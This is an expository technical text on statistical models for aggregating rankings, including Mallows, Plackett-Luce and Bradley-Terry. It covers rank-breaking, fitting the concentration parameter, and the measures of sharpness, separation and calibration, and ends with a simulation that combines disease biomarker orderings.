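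Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, proved that using all pairs from complete rankings is consistent, while using only neighbours (A above B and B above C, but not A above C) is not, unless all items have equal weight. If A, B and C have weights 4:2:1, A beats C in 80% of all rankings but in only 73% of those where they are neighbours. When A does much better than C, B often comes between them, so using only neighbours drops many of A's clearest wins. More data of the same kind would not correct this, and the aggregate would remain less sharp than it should be.

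*Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) gives the exact condition, which is that an analyst who compares the item in a given position with any item below it must compare it with all of them. The reason is Luce's axiom. When an evaluator chooses from a set that contains both A and C, the odds of choosing A rather than C are w_A to w_C, whatever else is in the set. Comparing the chosen item with every rejected one preserves these odds. For the worst-first model the rule is reversed, and the analyst must compare each item used with all the items above it.

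Incomplete reports can violate the condition even when the analyst uses every available pair. Suppose evaluators say only which of A, B and C is worst. C is worst in 64 of 105 rankings and A in 11, so A beats C in 64 of the 75 resulting pairs, or 85%. Here the bias exaggerates the difference between the items and makes the aggregate too sharp.

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, correct both the selection of pairs and their weighting. They use an item only if the report determines its order relative to every other item the evaluator saw, and they compare it with every item below it. Suppose a report ranks A above B and D, B above C, both C and D above E, and E above F. It contains 13 comparisons, including those that follow by transitivity. The method keeps the five that place A above another item and the one that places E above F. It discards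 the other seven, including B above C.

They then divide the weight of each item's comparisons by the number of items below it. Each of A's five comparisons counts for one fifth, and E's single comparison counts in full, so each choice has a total weight of one. A complete ranking of ten items therefore counts 4.5 times as much as a complete ranking of three, instead of 15 times as much.

In simulations with 1,024 items, where each evaluator gave a top list from a random 128 of them, this weighting was as accurate as maximum likelihood and more accurate than equal weights. Equal weights are consistent for such lists but do not use all the information in them. Maystre and Grossglauser likewise found that unweighted pairs lose more accuracy as rankings get longer. When Khetan and Oh drew pairs at random from less complete reports, adding evaluators did not remove the error in the estimates,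 however many they added. With few evaluators, though, such a biased estimate can have a smaller error because it varies less from sample to sample.

Even with consistent estimates of the weights, the analyst has to choose how to turn them into full rankings. For the two rankings ABC and CAB, the Plackett-Luce fit gives its most probable ranking, ACB, a probability of 34%. Putting the Bradley-Terry weights from the same rankings into the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model gives ACB a probability of 46%.

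## The Mallows model of rankings scattered around a centre

The Mallows model has a central ranking, which is the most probable one, and a single number, the concentration θ, which sets how fast probability falls with distance from the centre. Sharpness is therefore a parameter, which an analyst can estimate from the reports or choose. The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models instead give every item a score, and the aggregate is sharp when the scores are far apart.

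### The model

In the form that Colin Mallows described in 1957, the energy of a ranking σ is θ times its Kendall distance from the central ranking σ₀, so

P(σ) = e^(−θ d(σ, σ₀)) / Z = φ^(d(σ, σ₀)) / Z, with φ = e^(−θ).

Each additional reversed pair multiplies the probability by φ. If φ = 1, all rankings are equally probable, and as φ approaches 0, the centre takes all the probability. The normalising constant Z is a sum over m! rankings, but for the Kendall distance it reduces to a short product:

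Z = (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

With centre ABC and φ = 1/2, Z is 1.5 × 1.75 = 21/8. ABC then has probability 8/21, or 38%. ACB and BAC have 4/21 each, BCA and CAB have 2/21 each, and CBA has 1/21.

If the centre is ABC, then ACB and BAC are equally probable, because swapping any two neighbours in the centre gives a ranking at the same distance from it. The model therefore cannot make A a clear favourite while leaving B and C nearly level, as a Plackett-Luce model can. Other distances give other versions of the model, and squared differences in position give the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced scores.

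Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, connect the model to Condorcet's voters. The evaluator privately compares the items in pairs and starts again if the results contain a cycle, as in the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model, but gets every comparison wrong with the same probability p. The resulting rankings follow a Mallows model with φ = p/(1 − p), so φ = 1/2 means each comparison is right two times in three.

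As before, discarding the cycles increases the favourite's share, but here only for pairs of items that are not neighbours in the centre. With centre ABC, A is above C in 76% of the remaining rankings, while the share with A above B stays at two thirds.

This procedure is a hopeless way to draw long rankings. With ten items and φ = 1/2, only about one round in 280,000 is free of cycles. Doignon and colleagues found a much faster method in 2004, which inserts the items one at a time in their central order. The i-th item goes into position j of the growing list with probability

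φ^(i−j) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(i−1)).

For centre ABC and φ = 1/2, B goes below A with probability 2/3 and above A with probability 1/3. C then goes last with probability 4/7, in the middle with 2/7 and first with 1/7. CAB therefore has probability 2/3 × 1/7 = 2/21, as before. The method works because an item that goes above r earlier items reverses r pairs, so the exponents of φ add up to the Kendall distance, and the denominators multiply to Z.

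### Estimating the centre and the concentration

If K evaluators each rank all the items, the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L = −θ Σ d(σ_k, σ₀) − K log Z, with the sum running over evaluators.

Because Z does not depend on the centre, the most likely centre for any positive θ is the ranking with the smallest total distance to the inputs, called the Kemeny ranking. Finding it is NP-hard, so exact search can become impractical for long lists. According to Collas and Irurozki's *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (2021), analysts usually substitute the Borda ranking, which takes little more time to compute than sorting. Lu and Boutilier instead start from a provisional ranking and swap adjacent items for as long as a swap reduces the total distance.

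Once the centre is fixed, setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives a simple condition. The average distance that the model predicts must equal the average distance in the data. The predicted average is

mφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i), with i running from 1 to m.

For Ruth's ABC and Sam's CAB, the three tied Kemeny rankings (ABC, ACB and CAB) are each at an average distance of 1 from the two reports. The Mallows model predicts this average distance when φ is about 0.57 (and θ, by coincidence, is also about 0.57). Whichever of the three the analyst picks as the centre has a probability of 34%, the same as the Plackett-Luce fit gave ACB. This is well below the 46% from putting Bradley-Terry weights into the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model.

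With few evaluators, the fitted θ is too high, because the analyst chooses the centre closest to the reports. With one evaluator, the best centre is that evaluator's own ranking, at distance 0, so the fitted θ is infinite. If two people rank ten items at random, they disagree on 22.5 pairs on average, and the best centre is 11.25 pairs from each. The fitted φ is then about 0.65, although the true value is 1.

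A fitted θ describes how widely the evaluators scatter around the centre. How firmly the data identify the centre also depends on the number of evaluators. With one report of ABC and one of CAB, each of the three tied centres is about three times as likely as any of the other three orderings. With ten reports of each, θ is still 0.57, but the ratio rises to about 90,000. Rankings drawn from the fitted Mallows model would be as varied as before, but draws from the distribution of possible centres would almost always be one of the three tied centres. An analyst who measures sharpness from repeated draws has to say which distribution they come from.

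Using a single θ also assumes that all evaluators are equally reliable. Collas and Irurozki relax this assumption by modelling a mixture of experts and non-experts who share a centre but have different concentrations. They separate the groups using each ranking's average distance to all the others, which is smaller for the experts. They prove that this works, given enough rankings, when the non-experts are on average more than twice as far from the centre as the experts. MallowsPO, a method for training language models on preferences, instead lets the spread vary from prompt to prompt.

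### Reports that leave items out

Under Plackett-Luce, the chance that A finishes ahead of C does not depend on B. Under Mallows it does, if B lies between them in the centre. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, give the probability that two items r places apart in the centre come out in their central order:

[1 − r(1 − φ)φ^r / (1 − φ^r)] / (1 − φ^(r+1)).

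At φ = 1/2, the probability that a ranking puts two items in the same order as the centre is 0.667 for neighbours, 0.762 for items two places apart and 0.934 for items five places apart, such as A and F in ABCDEF. Suppose the centre is ABC and an evaluator reports only that A is above C. An analyst who applies a two-item Mallows model with the same φ gets 0.667, but the full model gives 0.762. The two-item model is correct only if the reported items are next to each other in the centre. The analyst cannot tell in advance whether they are, because the centre is unknown.

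The correct likelihood of a partial ranking is the total probability of all the full rankings that fit it. For a top-k list, Collas and Irurozki show that this total is φ^d × Z(m − k)/Z(m), where Z(m) is the normalising constant for m items and d is the number of pairs that the list shows to be reversed relative to the centre. With centre ABCDEF and φ = 1/2, Sam's CAB has probability 3.5% as a top-three list. As a ranked subset it has probability 9.5%, which is easy to calculate only because A, B and C are adjacent in the centre. For arbitrary sets of comparisons, Lu and Boutilier prove that computing the likelihood is at least as hard as counting all the orderings that fit a partial order, a problem with no known fast general method.

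They therefore estimate it by sampling. Their sampler inserts items one at a time, as before, but allows only positions that do not contradict the report. If the report is "A above C" and the centre is ABC with φ = 1/2, the sampler produces ABC, ACB and BAC with probabilities 44%, 22% and 33%. The correct values are 50%, 25% and 25%. BAC comes up too often because the sampler does not reduce the probability of inserting B above A, even though doing so leaves C only one permitted position. The sampler is exact for top-k lists, and its average error was small in their tests on random comparisons. An extra step that accepts or rejects each draw can remove the error.

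To fit the model, Lu and Boutilier use the sampler to complete every report under the current centre and φ, re-estimate both from the completed rankings, and repeat. They assume that whether a comparison is missing does not depend on the underlying ranking, but acknowledge that this is not always realistic.

Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, fit the same model but report a probability distribution over centres and concentrations instead of a single best estimate. They start with all centres equally probable and a broad prior for the concentration. Their algorithm alternates between filling in each evaluator's missing positions and updating the centre and the concentration. Its output gives, for example, the probability that C belongs in the top two, which Lu and Boutilier's method does not provide. The method also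 works with distances other than Kendall's. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) completes reports in a similar way and includes an error parameter that allows one person's comparisons to contradict each other.

Both methods assume that each evaluator has a ranking of all m items, though most of it may be hidden. *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos, 2020) drops this assumption. In its selective Mallows model, an evaluator who sees a subset of the items draws a ranking from a separate Mallows model for that subset. The centre is the overall central ranking with the unseen items deleted, θ is the same for every subset, and the normalising constant depends only on θ and the subset's size. Applying the Mallows formula to the seen items alone, which is a mistake in the full model, is therefore correct here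 by definition. For example, at φ = 1/2, a person who sees only A and C puts A first with probability 0.667, whether or not B lies between them in the central ranking.

The selective likelihood is easy to compute, and the most likely centre is again the ordering that contradicts the fewest comparisons. For Ruth, Sam and Vera, the same three orderings remain tied, with two contradictions each. The model predicts two contradictions when φ is about 0.28. Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce have no finite best-fitting scores for these reports, but the selective model has a finite θ because the same θ applies to every pair. The disagreement over C therefore also determines the probability that the model gives to B ranking above F, although nobody compared those two. Fotakis and colleagues prove that a simple majority-based method recovers the true centre from few reports if every pair appears together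 often enough, a condition these reports don't meet.

In the selective model, someone who sees only two answers is as likely to put the best and the worst in the wrong order as two adjacent in the ranking. That is hard to believe if the best answer is excellent and the worst is nonsense. In the full model, people are less likely to misorder answers that are further apart, but the distance depends only on how many answers lie between them. Adding an answer between A and C therefore raises the predicted probability that people will prefer A to C, even if none of them has seen the new answer.

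Feng and Tang, in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, keep a single distribution over full rankings but change the distance. Their distance counts only neighbours in the evaluator's ranking that are in the wrong order, and penalises them more the nearer they are to the top. Choices from any subset then have a simple formula, and at φ = 1/2 every pair appears in the same order as in the centre two thirds of the time. The drawback is that, with centre ABC and the same φ, BCA is twice as probable as BAC, although BCA reverses two pairs and BAC only one.

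### The same θ with different numbers of items

A value of θ that gives widely scattered rankings of three items gives very similar rankings of fifty. At a fixed φ below 1, the average distance from the centre grows roughly in proportion to m, while the number of pairs grows with the square of m. With φ = 1/2:

| Items | Average share of pairs reversed | Chance of drawing the exact centre | Chance that the centre's top item comes first |
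|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 38% | 57% |
| 10 | 16% | 0.3% | 50% |
| 50 | 4% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 50% |

The draws become more alike as the list gets longer, but any particular ranking, including the centre, becomes less probable. Whether the longer list has the sharper aggregate therefore depends on how the analyst measures sharpness. With ten items, φ would have to rise to 0.73 to keep the share of reversed pairs at 30%.

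Boehmer and colleagues examined college football rankings, daily Spotify song charts and stages of the Tour de France. In all three, a measure closely related to the share of reversed pairs stayed about constant as the number of items changed. The φ that matched the Spotify data therefore rose from about 0.6 for lists of 50 to 60 songs to about 0.8 for 160 songs. Boehmer and colleagues recommend fixing the expected share of reversed pairs instead of φ when generating artificial data. If φ is fixed, an algorithm may seem to do better on longer lists only because the data are easier. Fixing φ may still be the better choice when the added items are all worse than the existing ones, as when a list of the best smartphones grows from ten entries to twenty.

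They also imagine a company that asks people to rank 5 conventional advertisements and 25 provocative ones, and estimates φ at 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. The expected shares of reversed pairs are 25% and 35%, so opinions differ more about the provocative ones, but by much less than the company might conclude from the two values of φ.

The meaning of θ also depends on the units of distance. Some analysts multiply θ by the number of reversed pairs, and others by the normalised distance. Vitelli and colleagues divide their parameter by m. For 18 items, the expected share of reversed pairs under each convention is:

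| Value of the parameter | Times the number of reversed pairs | Times that number divided by m | Times the normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 44% | 49% |
| 10 | less than 0.001% | 13% | 43% |

Random orderings would reverse 50%. A value of 10 can therefore mean almost perfect agreement or something close to chance.

### Setting θ by hand

Hao and Austerweil had only two to four partial rankings in each problem, and could not get a stable fit. They ran BayesMallows, software based on the method of Vitelli and colleagues, repeatedly on the same inputs and compared the resulting centres using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 0 when all items have the same average rank and 1 when the rankings are identical. W was about 0.1 for the BayesMallows fits and more than 0.9 for Bradley-Terry fits. They therefore took the centre from the Bradley-Terry fit and set θ by hand,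 using values of 1 and 10.

Some of the instability may have reflected real ties, since different runs can return different centres when several fit equally well. A Bradley-Terry fit that always returns the same order hides such a tie. However, W would be 0.44 even if the runs for Ruth and Sam returned ABC, ACB and CAB equally often. A value of 0.1 suggests either that the reports contained very little information about the centre or that the algorithm had not run for long enough.

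Setting θ by hand is reasonable for generating artificial data, where the experimenter wants to control the spread. Vitelli and colleagues suggest choosing a scale for a prior by deciding how large an error to expect and solving for the parameter that produces it, a method that would also work for θ. For 18 items, expecting a quarter of the pairs to be reversed gives a θ of about 0.27 per reversed pair, far below 1 or 10.

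If θ is set by hand, though, the sharpness of the aggregate is no longer evidence about the evaluators. With three items A, B and C, the central ranking has a probability of 49% at θ = 1 and 99.99% at θ = 10. These figures are the same whether Ruth and Sam both report ABC or Ruth reports ABC and Sam reports CAB.

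## Sharpness, separation and calibration of an aggregate ranking

The models' parameters can't be compared directly to see which model is sharper, because only the Mallows model has a concentration θ, and the same gap between two scores has different effects in the Plackett-Luce and Mallows-Bradley-Terry models. Hao and Austerweil therefore generate many aggregate rankings from each model and measure their sharpness, separation and calibration. Sharpness is how alike the generated rankings are. Separation is how often they have lower energy than random orderings, and calibration is how closely a ranking's energy follows its distance from the true order.

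### Sharpness as agreement between draws

Suppose a model generates N rankings of m items, and let R_i be the sum of item i's positions in them. The average of these sums is always N(m + 1)/2. Kendall's W measures how widely they spread around it:

W = 12 Σ (R_i − N(m + 1)/2)² / [N²(m³ − m)], with the sum running over items.

If the four draws are ABC, ABC, ACB and BAC, the ranks of A, B and C sum to 5, 8 and 11. The average sum is 8, so W = 12 × (9 + 0 + 9) / (16 × 24) = 0.56. W would be 1 if all four draws were identical.

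W can be computed from Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the positions in two rankings. If r is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of the N draws, then W = [(N − 1)r + 1]/N. With many draws, W is almost equal to r.

A few unrelated draws can have a W well above 0. Legendre (2005) notes in *Species Associations* that W is 0 for two exactly opposite rankings and 0.5 for two uncorrelated ones. For N random orderings, the average is 1/N. Hao and Austerweil found a W of about 0.1 for the centres from BayesMallows, which is what ten unrelated orderings would give on average. With 1,000 draws, the average falls to 0.001, so chance agreement is negligible.

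Because W depends only on the items' average positions, it can be low even when the draws have a clear pattern. If half the draws are ABC and half are CBA, every item has an average position of 2 and W is 0, the same as for a model that makes all six orderings equally probable. Yet the draws contain only two of the six orderings, perhaps because the evaluators belong to two groups with opposite preferences. W is also 0 for an even split among ABC, BCA and CAB, although two thirds of those draws put A above B. Legendre accordingly limits W to rankings that are all meant to estimate the same property. An analyst who finds a low W should look at the most frequent draws before concluding that there is no pattern.

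### Accuracy and certainty about the centre

A high W is no evidence that the aggregate is right. A program that ignores the reports and always returns CBA has a W of 1, whatever the true order is.

W also does not necessarily show how certain the central ranking is. Rankings drawn from the Mallows model fitted to Ruth's ABC and Sam's CAB have a W of 0.13, whether one person or ten report each ranking. But if all six possible centres were equally probable beforehand and φ stays at its fitted value, W for draws of the centre rises from 0.12 with one report of each ranking to 0.44 with ten. It cannot rise much further with more reports in the same proportions, because ABC, ACB and CAB remain tied as the most probable centres.

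If the evaluators instead favoured one centre, the W of the possible centres would approach 1 as more evaluators reported. To tell whether the data determine the aggregate ranking, an analyst therefore needs draws of the centre rather than draws from the fitted model.

### Calibration in forecasting and in ranking

In forecasting, sharpness is how concentrated the forecast probabilities are. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration is how well the probabilities agree with what happens, so it also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

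One of their examples shows why both matter. Each day's outcome is the sum of two independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first draw describes the current state of the weather, and the second is unpredictable. One forecaster observes the state and centres the forecast on it, with a standard deviation of 1. The other always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41. Each forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, but the first forecaster's intervals are 3.3 units wide and the second's are 4.7. Both sets of forecasts pass this test of calibration, but the first forecaster's are more useful because they are sharper.

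The same rule applies to rankings. When a model gives A an 80% chance of ranking above C, A should rank above C in about 80% of such cases. Suppose that evaluators compare pairs of A, B and C exactly as a Bradley-Terry model with weights 4:2:1 predicts. The Plackett-Luce model with those weights gives A the correct 80% chance of ranking above C, while the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model gives 86%. By the forecaster's standard, the extra sharpness of the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model is a fault here, because its probability is too high.

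Hao and Austerweil use the word "calibration" for something else. They want a ranking with lower energy to be closer to the true ranking:

E(σ) < E(τ) should imply d(σ, true ranking) < d(τ, true ranking).

They measure how closely this holds by generating 1,000 rankings and calculating the Spearman correlation between their energies and their Kendall distances from the true ranking. A correlation of 1 means that ordering the rankings by energy also orders them by distance from the true ranking.

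For the Mallows model with centre ABC, the correlation over the six orderings, each counted once, is 1 if the true order is also ABC, 0.48 if it is ACB, and −1 if it is CBA. Calibration in this sense therefore depends on the true order, and an analyst can calculate it only when that order is known, as in a simulation.

But it doesn't limit sharpness, because Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the energies. Multiplying them all by ten leaves the correlation unchanged for any given set of rankings. With three items, raising θ from 1 to 10 increases W from 0.33 to 0.9999 without changing the correlation. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated in Hao and Austerweil's sense while its probabilities are far too extreme.

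They also point out that good calibration does not guarantee a good final answer. If a search visits only orderings far from the truth, the model may correctly rank them by how close they are to it, but the search will still not find a good one.

### Separation

Separation compares the energy of a ranking that the model generates with the energy of a random permutation, using the model's own energy function for both:

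separation = P(E_model < E_random) + ½ P(E_model = E_random).

An ordering's score is the fraction of all possible orderings that have higher energy, with ties counted as half. The average score of a draw from the model is 0.5 if the model makes all orderings equally probable. For the Mallows model with centre ABC and φ = 1/2, ABC has lower energy than the other five orderings and ties with itself, so it scores 5.5/6. ACB and BAC each score 4/6, BCA and CAB each 2/6, and CBA 0.5/6. The average of these scores, weighted by the model's probabilities, is 0.671.

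The table compares three models of A, B and C. The values of W are for a large number of draws. The calibration row gives the values when the true order is ABC and each ordering is counted once.

| | Plackett-Luce, weights 4:2:1 | Mallows-Bradley-Terry, weights 4:2:1 | Mallows, φ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.381 | 0.432 | 0.381 |
| ACB | 0.190 | 0.216 | 0.190 |
| BAC | 0.229 | 0.216 | 0.190 |
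| BCA | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| CAB | 0.095 | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| CBA | 0.048 | 0.027 | 0.048 |
| Sharpness (W) | 0.218 | 0.322 | 0.184 |
| Separation | 0.690 | 0.723 | 0.671 |
| Calibration | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |

The Plackett-Luce and Mallows models give ABC the same probability, but the Plackett-Luce draws are more alike, mainly because Plackett-Luce gives more probability to BAC, which is close to ABC, and less to BCA, which puts A last. The Mallows-Bradley-Terry and Mallows models have the same calibration because they rank the six orderings by energy in the same way, but they differ most in sharpness.

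Although separation and W give the same order of models here, they measure different kinds of concentration. Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, defines a measure that depends only on how uneven a forecast's probabilities are. Sort the probabilities of the M possible outcomes from smallest to largest and call them p₁ to p_M. Then

S = Σ (2j − M − 1)p_j / (M − 1), with j running from 1 to M.

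S is 0 when all outcomes are equally probable and 1 when one outcome is certain. For rankings, M is m!, and separation follows directly from S:

separation = 1/2 + S(M − 1)/(2M).

For the Plackett-Luce column, S is 0.455 and separation is 0.5 + 0.455 × 5/12 = 0.690. With three items, separation cannot exceed 0.917, even for a model that always returns ABC, because a random permutation is also ABC one time in six.

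Neither S nor separation depends on whether the probable orderings resemble one another. A model that splits its probability evenly between ABC and CBA has a W of 0, but its separation of 0.833 is higher than that of any of the three models in the table. An even split between ABC and ACB has the same separation but a W of 0.75.

Hao and Austerweil introduce separation as a test of whether the true ranking fits the inputs better than noise does, but the formula does not include the true ranking. This causes no difficulty in their simulation, because a model generates the true ranking. With real evaluators, a model that concentrates its probability on the wrong orderings can have a separation close to 1.

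### Fitting the models to the same reports

The table sets the parameters by choice, so part of the difference in sharpness depends on which weights and which φ one regards as comparable. Fitting all the models to the same reports avoids this. Ruth's ABC and Sam's CAB have a W of 0.25 between them. With many draws from each fitted model, the values are:

| Method | W |
|---|---|
| Mallows | 0.13 |
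| Plackett-Luce | 0.21 |
| Mallows-Bradley-Terry, fitted directly to the rankings | 0.25 |
| Bradley-Terry weights put into the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model | 0.36 |

The direct fit matches the evaluators' agreement exactly, as it would for any set of complete rankings with a finite fit. In this model, a ranking's energy depends only on the items' positions, so maximum likelihood makes each item's expected position equal to its average position in the reports, just as a Bradley-Terry fit matches each item's wins. W depends only on average positions, so it has to match too.

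Hao and Austerweil's two-stage method produces rankings that agree with one another more than Ruth and Sam do. The evaluators' W is a useful benchmark for whether a model describes the variation among them. It is less useful when the goal is to estimate a single true order, because combining many noisy reports should give a more certain result than any one of them.

### Longer lists

The difference between the models grows with the number of items. Suppose the scores fall in equal steps of δ, so each item has e^δ times the weight of the next. For example, the weights 4:2:1 give δ = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The increase in energy from the best order to its reverse shows how heavily a model penalises the worst ranking.

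In the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model, reversing a pair replaces w_i / (w_i + w_j) by w_j / (w_i + w_j), which adds s_i − s_j to the energy. For two items r places apart, this difference is rδ. There are m − r such pairs, so reversing the whole list adds

δ Σ r(m − r) = δm(m² − 1)/6, with r running from 1 to m − 1.

In the Plackett-Luce model, the energy is the sum of the logarithms of the total weight remaining at each choice. When k items remain, the best order has left the k lightest items and the reverse order has left the k heaviest. The two groups are m − k places apart, so the heavier group weighs e^(δ(m − k)) times as much, and the energy at that step is higher by δ(m − k). Adding up the steps gives

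δ Σ (m − k) = δm(m − 1)/2, with k running from 1 to m.

In the Mallows model, reversing a pair adds θ, so reversing all m(m − 1)/2 pairs adds θm(m − 1)/2. This equals the Plackett-Luce total if θ = δ.

For m items, the Mallows-Bradley-Terry total is (m + 1)/3 times the Plackett-Luce total, which is also the average number of places between two items in a list. With three items, the ratio is 4/3. If each item has twice the weight of the next, ABC is 16 times as probable as CBA under Mallows-Bradley-Terry and 8 times as probable under Plackett-Luce. With 14 items, the ratio is 5. Under the same weighting, the best order is 2⁴⁵⁵ times as probable as its reverse under Mallows-Bradley-Terry and 2⁹¹ times as probable under Plackett-Luce.

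This does not always make the difference in W larger, because W cannot exceed 1 and gets close to 1 under every model when the list is long and δ is fixed. But adding items to a list often fills in the range of quality instead of extending it. If the best item always has four times the weight of the worst, with the other scores evenly spaced between them, going from three items to four lowers W from 0.218 to 0.177 under Plackett-Luce and raises it from 0.322 to 0.352 under Mallows-Bradley-Terry.

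With 14 such items, the Plackett-Luce W is 0.12, and with very long lists it settles at about 0.11. The best item ranks above the worst in 80% of draws, however many items lie between them. Under Mallows-Bradley-Terry, W approaches 1 as the list grows. The energy range grows roughly as m², while the logarithm of the number of orderings grows only as m log m, so the penalty on badly scrambled orderings eventually outweighs their number. For long lists, the same weights therefore give nearly identical rankings from draw to draw under Mallows-Bradley-Terry, but widely scattered ones under Plackett-Luce.

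### Squared differences in position

Another explanation for the steepness of the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model is that, when its scores are equally spaced, it is a Mallows model that measures distance by squared differences in position instead of by reversed pairs. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sketches a proof and credits the result to Mallows's 1957 paper.

Let c(i) be the position of item i in the best order, so that s_i = −δc(i), apart from a constant. Substituting this into the energy −Σ (m − σ(i))s_i gives

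E(σ) = constant − δ Σ σ(i)c(i).

The squared distance from the best order is

Σ (σ(i) − c(i))² = Σ σ(i)² + Σ c(i)² − 2 Σ σ(i)c(i).

The first two sums on the right are the same for every ranking, because each is 1² + 2² + … + m². The energy is therefore

E(σ) = (δ/2) Σ (σ(i) − c(i))² + constant,

which is the energy of a Mallows model with squared distance and concentration δ/2. With weights 4:2:1, for example, CBA is at a squared distance of 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 from ABC. Its probability is lower by a factor of e^(−4 log 2) = 1/16, as in the table.

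Swapping two items r places apart reverses 2r − 1 pairs but adds 2r² to the squared distance. These values are 1 and 2 for neighbours, and 25 and 338 for the first and last of 14 items. Squared distance therefore penalises large displacements much more heavily than the number of reversed pairs does, which keeps each item close to its central position in the draws.

The choice of distance can also change which of two rankings is more probable. Chen and colleagues compare the rankings BADC and ACDB when the true order is ABCD. Each reverses two pairs, so they are equally probable in the ordinary Mallows model. Their squared distances from the true order are 4 and 6, because BADC moves all four items by one place, while ACDB moves B by two places and C and D by one each. If each item has twice the weight of the next, the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model makes BADC twice as probable as ACDB. A reader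 who looks only at the top of the list might well prefer ACDB, because it has the right item first.

### Why separation stops distinguishing models

Separation approaches 1 quickly as lists get longer. The table shows this for the Mallows model with φ = 1/2. It also lists W for that model and for a Plackett-Luce model in which each item has twice the weight of the next.

| Items | Separation, Mallows | W, Mallows | W, Plackett-Luce |
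|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 14 | above 0.999 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

A random ordering of 14 items reverses 45.5 pairs of the central ranking on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. A draw from the Mallows model reverses about 11 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. The two distributions hardly overlap, and the overlap shrinks as the number of items m grows, because the difference between the averages grows roughly as m² while the larger standard deviation grows only as m^1.5.

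A high separation is also easy to reach because there are so many possible orderings. Fourteen items have about 87 billion orderings, and a model that spread its probability evenly over 870 million of them would still have a separation of 0.995. When every model under comparison scores this high, separation shows only that each differs from random guessing, while W can still differ substantially between them.

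Hao and Austerweil's method of generating rankings increases separation further. For every model except Plackett-Luce, their algorithm samples by proposing random swaps, but it returns the lowest-energy ranking it has visited rather than the last one. With three items and 500 proposed swaps, it would almost certainly visit ABC and return it every time, giving a W of 1 for both the Mallows and the Mallows-Bradley-Terry models in the earlier table. With longer lists, W depends on both the model and how close the search comes to the minimum energy before it ends.

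## A simulation that compares the sharpness of the models

Many people with dementia have more than one disease. Few datasets contain enough of these patients to show the order in which their biomarkers become abnormal, but the order is better known for each disease on its own. In a December 2025 paper, Hao and Austerweil combined the single-disease orders into a joint one. They tested several ranking models on simulated diseases, where they knew the true joint order, and then on a small group of real patients.

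### The design

The simulation draws on 18 biomarkers from a large study of Alzheimer's disease. For each case, Hao and Austerweil generated two to four partial rankings, each with 6 to 12 randomly chosen biomarkers in random order. They then used a ranking model to combine these into one joint order, which served as the truth. The models were Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce, pairwise preference, and Mallows with a Bradley-Terry centre and θ set by hand to 1 or 10.

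Each of these five versions produced ten joint orders for every combination of three patient numbers, three proportions of healthy participants and nine kinds of biomarker data, which makes 810 per version and 4,050 in total. To measure sharpness, 1,000 new joint orders were then generated with each version from the partial rankings behind each of the 4,050.

If all permitted numbers and lengths of rankings are equally likely, a joint order contains about 15 biomarkers on average, and slightly more than half of them appear in at least two rankings. Two random rankings disagree on the order of about half the pairs they share, so these inputs conflict far more than one would expect from people judging the same answers by the same standard.

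### The pairwise preference energy

The pairwise preference model is a form of majority voting. For each pair of items, let r_k(i, j) be 1 if evaluator k ranks i above j, −1 if evaluator k ranks j above i, and 0 if evaluator k did not rank both. The net vote for i over j is

v_ij = Σ λ_k r_k(i, j), with the sum running over evaluators,

where λ_k is the importance of evaluator k, normally 1. The energy of a ranking is minus the sum of the net votes that it respects:

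E(σ) = −Σ v_ij, with the sum running over all pairs in which σ puts i above j.

For Ruth's ABCD, Sam's CAB and Vera's DEF, the net vote for A over B is 2. The net vote for A over C is 0 because Ruth's and Sam's votes cancel out, and for A over E it is 0 because nobody compared them. The ranking ABCDEF agrees with ten of the 12 comparisons and contradicts two, so its energy is −(10 − 2) = −8.

With equal importance, the energy is twice the number of contradictions minus a constant, so the ranking with the lowest energy is the Kemeny ranking. Each extra contradiction multiplies a ranking's probability by e^(−2), or about 0.14. In Condorcet's model the factor is (1 − p)/p, which equals 0.14 when p = 0.88. An analyst who uses this energy in effect assumes that 88% of comparisons are right, however much the evaluators agree or disagree.

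### Sharpness, separation and calibration

Hao and Austerweil report these averages:

| Model | Sharpness (W) | Separation | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.78 to 0.85 |
| Pairwise preference | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| Mallows, θ = 10 | 0.61 | 1.00 | not measured |
| Mallows, θ = 1 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.91 to 0.98 |

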